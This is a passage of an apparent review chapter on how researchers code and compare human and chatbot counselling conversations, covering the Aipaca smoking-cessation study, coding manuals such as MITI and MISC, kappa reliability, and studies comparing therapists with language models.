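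Concannon and colleagues also explain why telling someone what they feel is delicate. In a call to a child protection helpline, an officer says that the caller sounds very upset. "You sound" shows that the officer is judging from the caller's voice, and it leaves room for the caller to correct the officer. A tag such as "aren't you?" also invites the caller to confirm or reject the description. In February 2023, the researchers told two voice assistants that they were stressed. Siri expressed sympathy and gave some advice, while Google Home described the user's state of mind and asked how it could help. An assistant with only one typed sentence to go on has a much weaker basis for such a description than the officer had.

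### The Aipaca sessions

In *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, Liu, Calle and colleagues (2025) analysed complete counselling sessions turn by turn, which is still rare for conversations with a language model. Aipaca, a text chatbot built on GPT-4, follows a standard framework for helping smokers: ask about tobacco use, advise on ways of quitting, assess readiness, assist with a plan, and arrange a date to stop. Twenty-nine American smokers, recruited through an online work platform, each had one session in May or June 2024, for a total of 1,514 turns.

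The researchers examined the transcripts for adjacency pairs, formulations, question sequences and references to earlier talk. Two of them built up a codebook at weekly meetings and settled disagreements by discussion. The study is a hybrid because the researchers used a codebook, which Sacks would have objected to, but also tried to show how particular exchanges worked.

The researchers identified three recurring patterns. Aipaca and the smokers both referred back to earlier talk, such as a reason for quitting or a previous attempt. Aipaca often restated what the smoker had said, then asked a question to draw out more. Sessions tended to move from smoking history, through motives and obstacles, to a plan they worked out together. The researchers conclude that the chatbot consistently built on what participants had contributed, and participants said similar things in interviews. One reported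 feeling "heard and understood". Another was impressed that it remembered piano playing as something to do during a craving.

In the transcripts, Aipaca does seem to pick up on what people tell it across a long session, which ELIZA could do only by accident. It is unclear how much of this GPT-4 would do unprompted, because the developers had instructed Aipaca to use open questions, reflections, affirmations and summaries. They had also built in a structure to make sure it covered smoking history, motives, triggers and a plan, so the movement towards a plan is largely a result of the design.

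Liu and colleagues also suggest that the sessions led people from brief factual answers to more personal ones. Participant 21, for example, at first wrote replies such as "35 years" and later described a month without cigarettes, the irritability and bad sleep, and giving in under stress at work and at home. This may reflect growing trust, but almost anyone's answers would get longer with these questions, because "35 years" fully answers how long someone has smoked, while explaining a failed attempt to quit means telling a story.

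The shortest session had 50 turns and the longest had 112. If the 29 sessions totaled 1,514 turns, at least 26 of them must have had exactly 50. Either something fixed the length of most sessions or one of these figures is wrong. A fixed length would matter for this kind of analysis, because how people end a conversation is often informative.

No human counsellor took part. After the session, participants rated their readiness to quit at 6.83 on a ten-point scale, up from 5.76, and their confidence and their knowledge of quitting methods also rose. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of this came from the counselling and how much from spending half an hour thinking about smoking. It also didn't compare sessions with more and less of the three patterns, so it can't show that the patterns produced the change.

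### Paraphrases without a chance to object

The therapist in Ward 22 learned something because her client rejected her formulation. A language model can easily produce the wording of a formulation, but whether that wording serves the same purpose depends on how the user can respond and what the model then does.

Aipaca usually follows a restatement immediately with a question. When one participant wrote that stress brought on cravings, the chatbot replied that stress was a big one for a lot of people, and asked whether it was work, family or particular situations. This leaves the participant almost nothing to reject, because the reply turns their remark into a general truth about smokers and the question determines what should come next.

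A second exchange is closer to a real formulation. Aipaca tells a participant that family is a big reason for quitting, then asks how quitting will affect that relationship. The participant replies that they don't want their children to see them smoke, or to be out of breath when they play together. This answers the question and also confirms the restatement, more fully than a "yes" would have. Aipaca calls this a strong motivator and suggests involving the family in the plan, since they could give support when cravings hit. The participant had talked about family as children who shouldn't see them smoke, but Aipaca now proposes the family as helpers during a craving. A partner might be glad to do that, but the role is less suited to a young child. Aipaca asks how the participant feels about the idea, which gives them a chance to object, but the published excerpt ends before they reply.

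Human counsellors also follow a paraphrase with a question, so the length of a turn probably makes a bigger difference than its format. In the experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), human listeners wrote an average of 14.67 words per turn and the chatbot wrote 56.63. A fifteen-word turn has room for roughly one action, which the other person can respond to. A turn of nearly sixty words can hold a paraphrase, some validation, a suggestion and a question, and most people will answer the question.

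How much an analyst can infer from the absence of an objection depends on how many claims the last turn made. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* describes conversation as adding to a store of things both parties take as agreed, which excludes anything one party rejects. People seldom announce that they accept something, and moving on to the next topic can be enough to indicate it. Inferring acceptance is fairly safe if the last turn made only one claim. If it made several and ended with a question, a user who answers only the question may have accepted the claims, skimmed them, or decided that correcting them was too much trouble.

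Typing makes it easier in some ways for a user to object to a paraphrase. The paraphrase stays on the screen, nobody interrupts, and the user can take ten minutes to work out what is wrong with it. Disagreeing with a program may also be easier than disagreeing with a therapist. Several Aipaca users valued its lack of judgement, and one felt more comfortable with it than with relatives who had never smoked. So users often have a chance to reject a paraphrase, even if the reply's design does little to encourage it.

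A more serious problem is a rejection that makes no difference. Suppose the chatbot tells the carer from the invented exchange that they must be frightened of another fall, and the carer writes back, "Not really, I'm angry that my brother won't take a turn." The chatbot thanks them for clarifying and suggests a handrail. This suggestion still depends on the interpretation the carer has just rejected, even though the thanks look like uptake. To count as uptake, the correction has to change what the chatbot says next, for example by leading it to ask about the brother. Chat models can do this, but whether they do it reliably is a question for the study of conversational repair.

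The Aipaca paper can't settle the matter because none of its published exchanges shows a user rejecting a restatement. One participant reported that the chatbot had correctly taken "wait" to mean "weight", which is impressive, but the user didn't have to correct it. Some interview comments are less encouraging. One person found it tiring that the chatbot kept returning to the topic, and another compared it to "a helicopter mom". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its strict redirection sometimes strained rapport. A transcript of a user trying to change the subject and the chatbot steering back would have been more informative than another example of smooth continuity.

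A paraphrase that gives the user no real chance to object may still be worth having, since people like to see that someone or something has registered what they wrote. But it doesn't check understanding, so neither the model nor a researcher should treat the user's silence as confirmation. If the user does object and nothing changes, the paraphrase has failed as a formulation, even if its wording is accurate. Human therapists can also mistake silence for agreement. The client who wanted to go sailing hadn't responded to the therapist's point, and the therapist later presented it as the client's own opinion.

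### The limits of small collections

Holmes and colleagues searched 473 recorded interactions for advice phrased with "just" that came after earlier advice had met resistance. They call the resulting collection small even for conversation analysis, and their paper analyses two cases. They did not try to estimate how common the practice is. They argue that generalisability is irrelevant because a practice that occurs even once, and that the participants visibly treat as meaningful, is available to speakers of the language.

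This defence is reasonable for the kind of claim they make. One well-analysed case can show that a practice exists, how its parts fit together, and how it affects the next turn. It can also refute a claim that something never happens. One clear example of a chatbot abandoning a rejected paraphrase and building on the correction would show that such systems can do it. Close reading can also suggest what to count. For example, noticing how the word "just" affected Katharine gives researchers a reason to code advice for that word.

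The argument applies less well to language models. People who share a language also share ways of using it, so a practice that works for two friends on the telephone is likely to make sense to others. An exchange with Aipaca shows what GPT-4 did in 2024 under one set of instructions, but another model, or the same model with a different prompt, might never do it.

Findings from small collections also depend on who chose the examples. Liu and colleagues write that Aipaca "frequently" restated what participants had said and that both parties "regularly" referred to earlier talk, but they give no counts, although they had every turn of every session. Their excerpts show the practices working well, so a reader can't tell whether failed restatements were absent, rare or less suitable as illustrations. To compare Aipaca with human counsellors, researchers would need to define restatement, apply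 the same definition to both, and count the turns where one could have occurred as well as those where it did.

Researchers can, in one respect, study how often a model gives each kind of response more easily than they can with a person. Jenny answered Katharine only once, and no researcher can repeat that conversation to find out what else she might have said. A researcher can give a model the same transcript two hundred times and count how many of its responses contain advice, questions or paraphrases. As with Zhan and colleagues' trained models, though, the researcher would not learn how Katharine would have replied to any of those responses.

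## How therapy process coding works and how reliable it is

Process coding is the established way to compare how often two helpers, such as Aipaca and a human counsellor, do the same thing. It produces a list of codes, whose quality depends on how well the codes are defined and how well people or models apply them.

### From transcript to codes

Coders start by dividing the transcript into units. Because a helper can do several things in one turn, many schemes use a unit smaller than the turn, the utterance, which is a single complete thought. In *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, Houck, Moyers and colleagues give the example of a counsellor who asks why a client would like to quit drinking. The client answers in one turn that he wants to go to work without a hangover, have a liver left at retirement, make his grandchildren proud, and take his wife out to dinner without making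 a scene. The coder counts four reasons for change.

Deciding where one thought ends takes judgement. Two questions on different topics count as two utterances, but a question followed by a more precise version of itself may count as one. Whoever divides the transcript has to know the codes well, because two phrases that deserve different codes are by definition separate utterances. Houck and colleagues advise that this person should generally not code the same session.

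The coder then gives each utterance one code from the manual, and often has to check the client's previous turn to choose it. Suppose a counsellor says "That's great!" If the client has just reported that the Mets won the World Series, Houck and colleagues code the remark as filler. If the client has reported not drinking at the victory party, it is an affirmation. If the client's daughter has got into Harvard, it is support, because an affirmation has to be about the client.

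A coder applying this procedure to the invented chatbot's second reply to the sleepless carer might mark "It's understandable to feel anxious at night" as support, "your worry shows how much you care" as an affirmation, the claim about slow breathing as information, the breathing instructions as advice, and the offer to try it tonight as a closed question. These five codes describe the reply fairly, but none records that the carer had just said that getting to sleep wasn't the problem. The coder could register this only in a separate overall empathy score, which Houck and colleagues lower when a counsellor misinterprets the client.

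### What the main manuals measure

Clara Hill's helping skills system describes in general terms what counsellors do. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1978 scheme that put each counsellor response into one of several mutually exclusive categories. Hill later arranged the skills in three stages. Open questions and reflections help a client explore a problem, challenges and interpretations help them gain insight into it, and direct guidance helps them act. Teachers use the categories to show trainees which skills they rely on, and researchers use them to study counselling utterance by utterance.

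The two best-known manuals for motivational interviewing are more specialised. In this style of counselling, the helper tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing a behaviour such as drinking. Coders call what a client says in favour of the change "change talk", and what they say against it "sustain talk". The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) has 17 basic categories for the counsellor's utterances, a set for the client's, and seven overall ratings of the session. Like MI-SCOPE, one of its predecessors, it also keeps the utterances in order. Martin, Moyers and colleagues developed MI-SCOPE to study the sequence of exchanges between therapist and client.

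*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) describes a quicker tool, the MITI, for judging how well a clinician uses motivational interviewing. Researchers can use it to check that the clinicians in a trial delivered the intended treatment, and supervisors can use it to give feedback. The coder usually listens to a random 20-minute segment, tallies a short list of clinician behaviours, and scores the clinician from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities: empathy, partnership, encouraging change talk, and not dwelling on sustain talk.

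When coders using the MITI are unsure, they follow default rules. They choose fewer utterances over more, a simple reflection over a complex one (which adds meaning to what the client said), and giving information over persuading. These rules help coders agree, but they also push the counts in a known direction. For example, clinicians who persuade subtly will tend to be coded as less persuasive than they are.

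MITI coders record each code only once per turn, so four questions in one turn count as one. A human counsellor who takes many short turns can therefore accumulate more codes than a chatbot that puts the same content into a few long ones. The manual may also be unsuitable for conversations that aren't aimed at a particular change. The carer has not come to change a behaviour, so a coder would have to invent a goal before scoring the helper on pursuing it.

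McCarthy and Barber (2009), in *The Multitheoretical List Of Therapeutic Interventions (MULTI)*, introduced a 60-item inventory for comparing therapists of different schools. The items are grouped under eight orientations, including psychodynamic, cognitive and person-centred therapy. A rater judges how typical each item was of a whole session, which describes the therapy without grading it. According to *Development of a measure quantifying helpful psychotherapy interventions*, observers need long professional training before they can use the inventory.

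Judgements about a whole session don't transfer easily to a single turn. In *Psychotherapy is Not One Thing*, Mehta and colleagues (2022) trained models to label individual therapist turns by orientation. The models scored 0.5 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and between 0.36 and 0.67 for single orientations. Baldo and colleagues later condensed the inventory into ten categories meant for single turns. Alliance ruptures have their own manual, the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS).

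### Training coders and measuring agreement

In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), an addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist learned the MITI from its manual and twenty example transcripts. They then practised in three rounds, discussing their disagreements, before coding 100 new transcripts without being told who or what the therapist was. This training is fairly typical. Coders who discuss their disagreements learn what the manual means, but they also pick up each other's habits, so a third person with only the manual might code differently.

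Researchers measure agreement by having two or more people code the same material independently. Suppose two coders each judge whether 100 turns contain advice. Both say yes on 20 turns and both say no on 60. On 10 turns only the first coder says yes, and on another 10 only the second does. They agree on 80 turns out of 100, so their observed agreement is 0.80.

They would have agreed on many of those turns by luck. Each coder says yes 30% of the time. If they had assigned their codes at random at that rate, both would have said yes on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the turns and no on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

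kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These labels slightly overstate agreement. In this example, at least one coder saw advice in 40 turns, and the coders agreed on only half of those.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two coders, and Krippendorff's alpha can also count partly matching sets of codes as partial agreement. For counts and overall scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between coders with the differences between sessions.

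Good average agreement can hide differences between individual coders. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.60 for four people using 11 MITI categories, but kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.52 to 0.75. The four then divided the study's dialogues among themselves and coded them alone, as coding teams usually do to save time. If one coder had received more of one system's dialogues, that coder's habits could have looked like a difference between systems.

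### Why rare codes give unstable values

Suppose the same two coders look for confrontation, and each finds it in 2 turns out of 100. If they pick the same two turns, kappa is 1.00. If they share only one, it falls to 0.49, and if they share neither, it is −0.02. Percentage agreement falls only from 100% to 98% and then 96%. Because both coders nearly always say no, they would agree on about 96% of turns by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply.

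In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026), two experienced facilitators coded 72 messages from practice sessions. One marked a single message as confrontation and the other marked none, which gave 98.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.00. Their kappa was 0.25 for simple reflections and 0.55 for complex reflections. For each of these codes, one facilitator marked four messages and the other marked three. The published percentages imply that they agreed on one simple reflection and two complex ones, so the whole difference in kappa comes from one message and is weak evidence that simple reflections are harder to code.

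Careful coders can therefore get a low kappa for a rare code, or a high one that they couldn't repeat. To interpret kappa, readers need to know how many times the code occurred and the confidence interval. For complex reflections, Cardozo and colleagues' interval ran from 0.10 to 1.00. Coding more sessions in which the event is likely also helps. The 100 transcripts in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* included 15 chosen because they departed from good practice, which probably gave the coders more departures to find.

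Coder agreement is harder to estimate for rare behaviors, which is a problem for anyone studying failures that develop across turns. Questions and reflections are common enough that coders can estimate agreement on them from a few sessions. But a client correcting the helper, or a helper arguing with a client, may happen once in a session or not at all.

### Counts, timing and transitions

The simplest way to use a coded session is to count the codes, but totals tend to look more reliable than the individual codes. The coders in the advice example both counted 30 pieces of advice, so comparing their totals would show perfect agreement, even though they agreed on the location of only 20. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* compares both kinds of reliability in interviews from five trials on alcohol and drug use. Session totals were generally more reliable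 than utterance codes, and the paper suggests that the usual way of reporting reliability for the MISC may be biased for this reason.

Reliable totals may be enough to tell which of two helpers gives more advice, but a researcher studying timing needs to know which turns contain the advice. Two helpers can have the same total even if one makes six suggestions in the first five minutes and the other makes six after half an hour of questions.

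A transition analysis counts how often one code follows another. The table below gives invented figures for two helpers, each of whom replies to 40 client turns. The client objects to something the helper said in 10 of those turns.

| Client's turn | Helper's next turn | Helper A | Helper B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Advice | 1 | 8 |
| Objection | Question or reflection | 9 | 2 |
| No objection | Advice | 15 | 8 |
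| No objection | Question or reflection | 15 | 22 |
| All turns | Advice | 16 | 16 |
| All turns | Question or reflection | 24 | 24 |

Both helpers give advice in 16 turns, so a frequency count does not distinguish them. But after the client objects, the probability of advice is 1/10 for helper A and 8/10 for helper B. Helper A usually tries to find out what is wrong, while helper B usually offers another suggestion. Comparing each probability with the helper's overall rate, 0.40 for both, shows that advice was less likely than usual after an objection for helper A and more likely for helper B. Zhan and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to find that chatbots repeat their own tactics.

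Transitions are harder to measure well than totals because the coder has to get both turns right. If each code is correct 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both are correct only 64% of the time. There are also fewer instances of each transition to count. Helper B's 0.80 comes from ten objections, so a change in two of them would make it 0.60 or 1.00. The order of events doesn't establish that one caused the other, because helper B's clients may have asked for a different suggestion while objecting to the first.

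### Language models as coders

Human coding is slow and expensive, so researchers were trying to automate it well before today's chat models. Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy*, used a statistical model of word patterns to code motivational interviewing. It was fairly accurate for some codes, including open questions, when the researchers totalled them over a session. It did noticeably worse than people on closed questions, and its most common error was to code them as open. This error would distort a comparison of open and closed questions but not a count of all questions.

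Language models have made automated coding much easier to set up, because a researcher can describe the codes in a prompt. Cardozo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 72 messages from two Spanish-language practice sessions on substance use, in which facilitators talked with a chatbot playing an adolescent. They gave the model instructions based on the coding manual and compared its codes with the two facilitators' codes. For open questions, agreement (kappa) was 0.69 between the model and one facilitator, 0.66 between the model and the other, and 0.70 between the two facilitators. For giving information, kappa was 0.91 for all three pairs.

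The model found no complex reflections. Cardozo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of inferring what a speaker leaves implicit, and they may be right. But the model may also have lacked context. They describe sending it the facilitators' messages, and if these came without the adolescent's replies, it had little chance of recognising a reflection of something the adolescent had said. The human coding contains only three or four complex reflections, too few to tell which explanation is correct.

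Other studies suggest that moderate or better agreement is possible on larger collections. Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, used language models both to divide transcripts into utterances and to code them, with an overall accuracy of 82%. But accuracy does not correct for chance agreement. A coder who never used the code for confrontation would still have matched the facilitators on that code for at least 98.6% of Cardozo and colleagues' messages.

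Microcounselling skills are the small, teachable behaviours that helpers use to build a session, such as reflective listening and open questions. *How can AI be used to strengthen the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy?* (Jahren, Hammerfald and Schmidt, 2025) describes work on fine-tuning language models to code these skills, partly because therapists improve with quick feedback and human coding is too slow to provide it. Baldo and colleagues describe the agreement figures in a 2026 study of therapist skill coding by Hammerfald and colleagues as similar to their own, which averaged 0.63 between pairs of psychologists. Human experts therefore disagree a good deal even about skills that seem easy to observe.

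Rating a client on the Experiencing Scale requires finer judgement than choosing a category. The scale runs from 1 to 7 and measures how deeply the client is engaging with their own feelings. In *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, ChatGPT rated 79 transcripts and reached moderate agreement with the reference ratings. The transcripts came from the scale's own manual, so the reference ratings are unusually authoritative, but ChatGPT may have been trained on some of the material.

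### Estimating the client's view of the alliance

Researchers can compare a model's ratings with the client's instead of a coder's. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 793 text-based counselling sessions with 82 clients of a Chinese online service. After each 50-minute session, the client rated the working alliance on 12 questions about goals, tasks and the bond with the counsellor. The researchers trained a fairly small language model to predict and explain these ratings from the transcript. They tested it only on clients whose sessions were not in the training data.

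The model's predictions correlated with the clients' ratings at 0.52 for goals, 0.50 for tasks and 0.46 for the bond. The counsellors' own ratings correlated with the clients' at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.22. The model's result is impressive for a program reading text, but the comparison is rather unfair to the counsellors. They used their own version of the questionnaire to report how the alliance seemed to them, and nobody had asked them to predict the client's answers or trained them on hundreds of examples.

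The model was also better at ranking sessions than at estimating their scores. On goals, its mean squared error was 1.00. The clients' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.02, so guessing the average every time would have given an error of about 1.04. A supervisor could reasonably use such predictions to choose which transcripts to read first, but shouldn't treat a predicted score for one session as the client's opinion.

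Li and colleagues examined some of the mistakes. In one session the client arrived late and left early, but the model inferred a high level of respect from the client's polite language. In another, the client first praised earlier sessions, then gave minimal replies and stopped taking part in the activities. The model gave too much weight to the praise. A reader following the client's turns in order would probably have noticed the change, so a model given a whole session can still miss how the session developed.

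They then applied the model to other sessions in which each utterance already had a code. The model predicted lower alliance scores for sessions in which clients reacted negatively to supportive turns, and higher scores for those in which clients reacted well to challenges. But a client's negative reply may by itself lower the model's prediction, so this finding about transitions is less useful than it would be if the clients had supplied the scores.

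Researchers can also build a new scale from a model's ratings and then check it against other measures, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did for therapist behaviour and rapport in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*. In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues had a model rate patients' engagement in 1,131 German therapy sessions. The eight items they kept were highly consistent with one another (reliability 0.953). This means the items measure something in common, but a model with a fixed bias could produce the same consistency. The scores' correlation of 0.413 with patients' own reports of their motivation is better evidence that the items measure engagement.

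### When the human coders disagree

*Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) describes coding by trained observers as the gold standard for checking how clinicians deliver a treatment. But when two trained observers agree only moderately, matching one observer's codes is not enough to show that a model is accurate, because the other observer would have coded some of the same material differently.

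Cardozo and colleagues compared a model with two human coders on a 21-item checklist of steps that the facilitators should have carried out. The human coders' kappa with each other was 0.53, while the model's was 0.67 with one of them and 0.26 with the other. Reporting only one of the model's kappas would be misleading, because the model agreed with one coder more than the humans agreed with each other, and with the other only about half as much. The figures don't establish that the coder it agreed with more was right. The confidence intervals also overlap, with only 42 ratings in all.

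A model could not agree with human coders as well as they agree with each other if it chose codes at random or relied on features unrelated to the ones people notice. If coders agree at 0.5 because each makes occasional, unrelated mistakes, a model that agrees with each of them at 0.5 may even be more accurate than they are, since their mistakes limit how well anyone can match them. But coders may also disagree because they understand a category differently, and then averaging their codes won't reveal a correct answer.

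Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three people with counselling training scored 96 counsellor utterances for how well they kept to the goal of change. Their average pairwise weighted kappa was 0.13, barely above chance, while two automatic judges agreed with each other at 0.73. The models may have applied the written instructions more consistently, or they may equally have learned the same associations from similar training text and made the same mistakes. The main judge's agreement with the humans' median score was 0.38. This suggests it detected part of what they were judging, but doesn't justify treating 0.73 as its accuracy.

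How much these errors matter depends on the comparison a researcher wants to make. If a coder misses a third of all reflections from human and AI helpers alike, a study will undercount both, but the one that reflects more will probably still have the higher count. If the coder misses reflections mainly in long replies, and the chatbot's replies are longer, the study will underrate the chatbot. A single kappa for the pooled transcripts can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to measure agreement separately for the human and the AI transcripts and check which codes are assigned too often or too rarely in each.

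## Coded replies to the same client messages

Even reliable codes can mislead if the human and AI helpers had different clients. Counsellors and chatbots will both ask and advise differently when clients are in crisis than when clients want to stop smoking. Several research teams have avoided this problem by having humans and models answer the same client messages, then coding all the replies with one scheme. Any difference in the codes should then come from the helpers or from the conditions they worked under.

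Researchers collect replies to the same client messages in two ways. In one, they write the client's messages in advance and send them in order, whatever the helper replies. In the other, they take the transcript of a real session, cut it off just before one of the therapist's turns, and have a model write that turn. They then replace the model's reply with the therapist's own and move on to the therapist's next turn.

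Both methods can show what a helper tends to do at a given point in a conversation but, like Zhan and colleagues' trained models, they can't show how the client would have reacted to it.

### Chatbots that advised too much

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) introduced the BOLT framework in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* and used it to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which developers have since replaced. They worked mainly from transcripts of 259 conversations in public videos, which mostly used motivational interviewing. An earlier team had judged 155 of these conversations to be high-quality and 104 low-quality. The models wrote therapist turns within the transcripts and also talked with simulated clients based on them. The researchers then used a GPT-4 classifier to check for 13 techniques, such as problem-solving, reflecting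 an emotion, or asking about an experience.

GPT-4 offered solutions 31.9 percentage points more often than the average human therapist, and 27.3 points more often than therapists in the low-quality sessions. It asked about clients' experiences 14.2 points less often than the average therapist. When clients expressed negative emotions, it was 18.1 points more likely than the average therapist to respond with problem-solving. Low-quality therapists tended not to reflect clients' needs and strengths, but GPT-4 did so more often than even the high-quality therapists.

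Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models often resembled low-quality therapists, but their results are more mixed. Across all their comparisons of how often and how early each technique occurred, and what prompted it, GPT-4 was closer to high-quality therapy in 33.7% and to low-quality therapy in 32.1%, with the rest unclear. Only GPT-3.5 was closer to low-quality therapy more often than to high-quality therapy. The standard they used, motivational interviewing, discourages unrequested advice, so a helper who advises a lot will look like a poor therapist even with clients who wanted advice.

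Chiu and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy at 75.6% for questions about experiences, one of the techniques on which the models differed most from humans, so the size of the 14-point gap is also uncertain.

The study included a small experiment on instructions. The researchers had originally told the models to act as professional therapists and mirror the style of earlier replies. When they added a sentence asking for more questions about the client's experiences, the share of GPT-4's replies that asked them rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. The published gaps imply that human therapists asked such questions in about 44% of their turns, so the added sentence took GPT-4 from asking less often than humans to asking more often. The same sentence had almost no effect on the larger Llama 2 model, which went from 48.0% to 46.5%.

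Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, scripted two scenarios of five or six client messages each. In one, a man is caught between his girlfriend and his parents. In the other, a person describes depression and social anxiety, then discloses suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message before seeing the next, as if they were texting a real person. The researchers sent the same messages to seven chatbots in May 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika. Two raters coded all the replies with categories from MULTI, the inventory of therapists' techniques.

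Over the two scenarios, therapists asked the client to elaborate 6.6 times on average and chatbots 3.4 times. Therapists made 3.0 suggestions and chatbots 7.4. The chatbots also reassured, affirmed and taught more often. Therapists averaged 2.7 self-disclosures, which here meant sharing their own feelings or experience of the conversation, and chatbots averaged 2.0. This difference was not significant (P = .37), although Scholich and colleagues write in the abstract that therapists used more self-disclosure. They tested eight codes without correcting for the number of tests. With a standard correction, only the differences in elaboration and suggestions would remain significant.

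The chatbots wrote 1,414.9 words on average and the therapists 392.5, which affects the two surviving results differently. Therapists asked for elaboration about 17 times per thousand words and chatbots about two times, so the chatbots asked less both per word and per conversation. But therapists made almost eight suggestions per thousand words and chatbots about five, so the chatbots made more suggestions per conversation only because they wrote more. The count per conversation is probably the better guide to what the client experiences, because a client would still receive more than twice as many suggestions from the chatbots.

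The therapists also read and commented on six of the chatbots' conversations. One pointed out that a chatbot was already advising a man about his girlfriend with no information on whether he had met her last week or three years ago. Another compared the advice to that of a trainee who wants to help and so tells clients what to do.

In the second scenario, the problem was partly timing. Therapists said they become directive when a client may be in danger, asking about plans and means and insisting on a call for help. The chatbots had been directive about everyday problems but became tentative here. Claude and a Character.ai chatbot each missed the first opportunity to give an emergency number and gave one only later. Counting suggestions would not distinguish advice about relaxing activities from a late crisis number.

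### Models that asked too much

In August 2026, Baldo and colleagues published a much more detailed comparison, with nearly opposite results. All eight authors work for Sword Health, a digital health company, so they may have a commercial interest in showing that developers can make models behave more like clinicians. They used three then-recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra.

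They coded ten "moves", which they had drawn up with clinical psychologists:

- Inquiry seeks information or more detail.
- Shared understanding includes paraphrasing, validating and simply showing attention.
- Interpretation offers an explanation the client hasn't given.
- Challenge tests a belief or points out a contradiction.
- Psychoeducation explains how something works, such as why avoidance keeps fear going.
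- Goal setting chooses what to work on.
- Action planning turns a goal into a concrete next step.
- Skill building guides the client through practising something during the session, such as slow breathing.
- Supporting change strengthens hope or motivation.
- Process alignment checks how the conversation itself is going, and includes acknowledging a mistake.

Five licensed psychologists who had not designed the coding scheme coded 868 therapist turns from 19 human transcripts and agreed moderately well (mean alpha 0.627). They agreed most on inquiry (0.710) and least on supporting change (0.185). Their agreement fell to 0.522 on simulated sessions that a model had led without special help, so the figures for those sessions are less reliable. A classifier based on another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did the rest of the coding. It agreed with the psychologists about as well as they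 agreed with one another.

The human transcripts came from a commercial collection of cognitive and behavioural therapy sessions, some of them recorded as training demonstrations. Each model wrote every clinician turn four times, given the real session up to that point. To see what the models did without a clinician's example to follow, the researchers also wrote 40 client profiles and had each model lead a session with each client, played by another language model.

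The table gives the percentage of turns containing each move, averaged over the three models. A turn can contain more than one move. The "tools" columns show results from the steering experiment described below.

| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing real sessions | Continuing, with tools | Models leading simulated sessions | Leading, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
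| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 49.4 |
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Challenge | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Goal setting | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Action planning | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Skill building | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Supporting change | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
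| Process alignment | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

When the models continued real sessions, they asked questions more than twice as often as the clinicians had at the same points. In one session, a client says that their marriage has ended and that they feel very low and anxious. The clinician proposes starting with the depression and asks if that sounds all right. In 14 of 16 replies, the models only asked for information, such as how long ago the divorce had happened. That is a sensible question, but it becomes a problem if the model keeps asking questions like it turn after turn.

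The models did almost as much skill building as the clinicians when continuing real sessions, but hardly any when leading their own. Baldo and colleagues explain that an exercise usually lasts several turns, so a model can continue one that a clinician has already started, but it rarely starts one itself. If the study had tested only the real sessions, the models would have seemed able to teach skills.

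Their example of a missed opportunity shows how similar replies with different codes can be. A client agrees to return to setting workers' pay rates, a task they have been avoiding. The clinician begins an exercise by having the client picture the moment just after announcing the new rates. Sixteen of 18 model replies counted only as inquiry, but some of them asked the client to imagine setting the rates and describe the worst that could happen, which is close to what the clinician did. However, the clinician set up a scene for the client to stay in, while the model asked for an answer.

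The order of moves differed too. In one real session, the clinician planned an action 42% of the way through, spent about 55 turns mostly asking questions, and returned to planning at 86%. In a simulated session led by GLM, the model planned actions at 53%, 58%, 62%, 67% and 69%, then summed up the plan at 91%. Baldo and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how readily the models moved to planning action. But they had also instructed the simulated client to respond to any suggestion with several messages of questions and doubts, which would keep almost any helper discussing the suggestion.

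### Giving the models a list of moves

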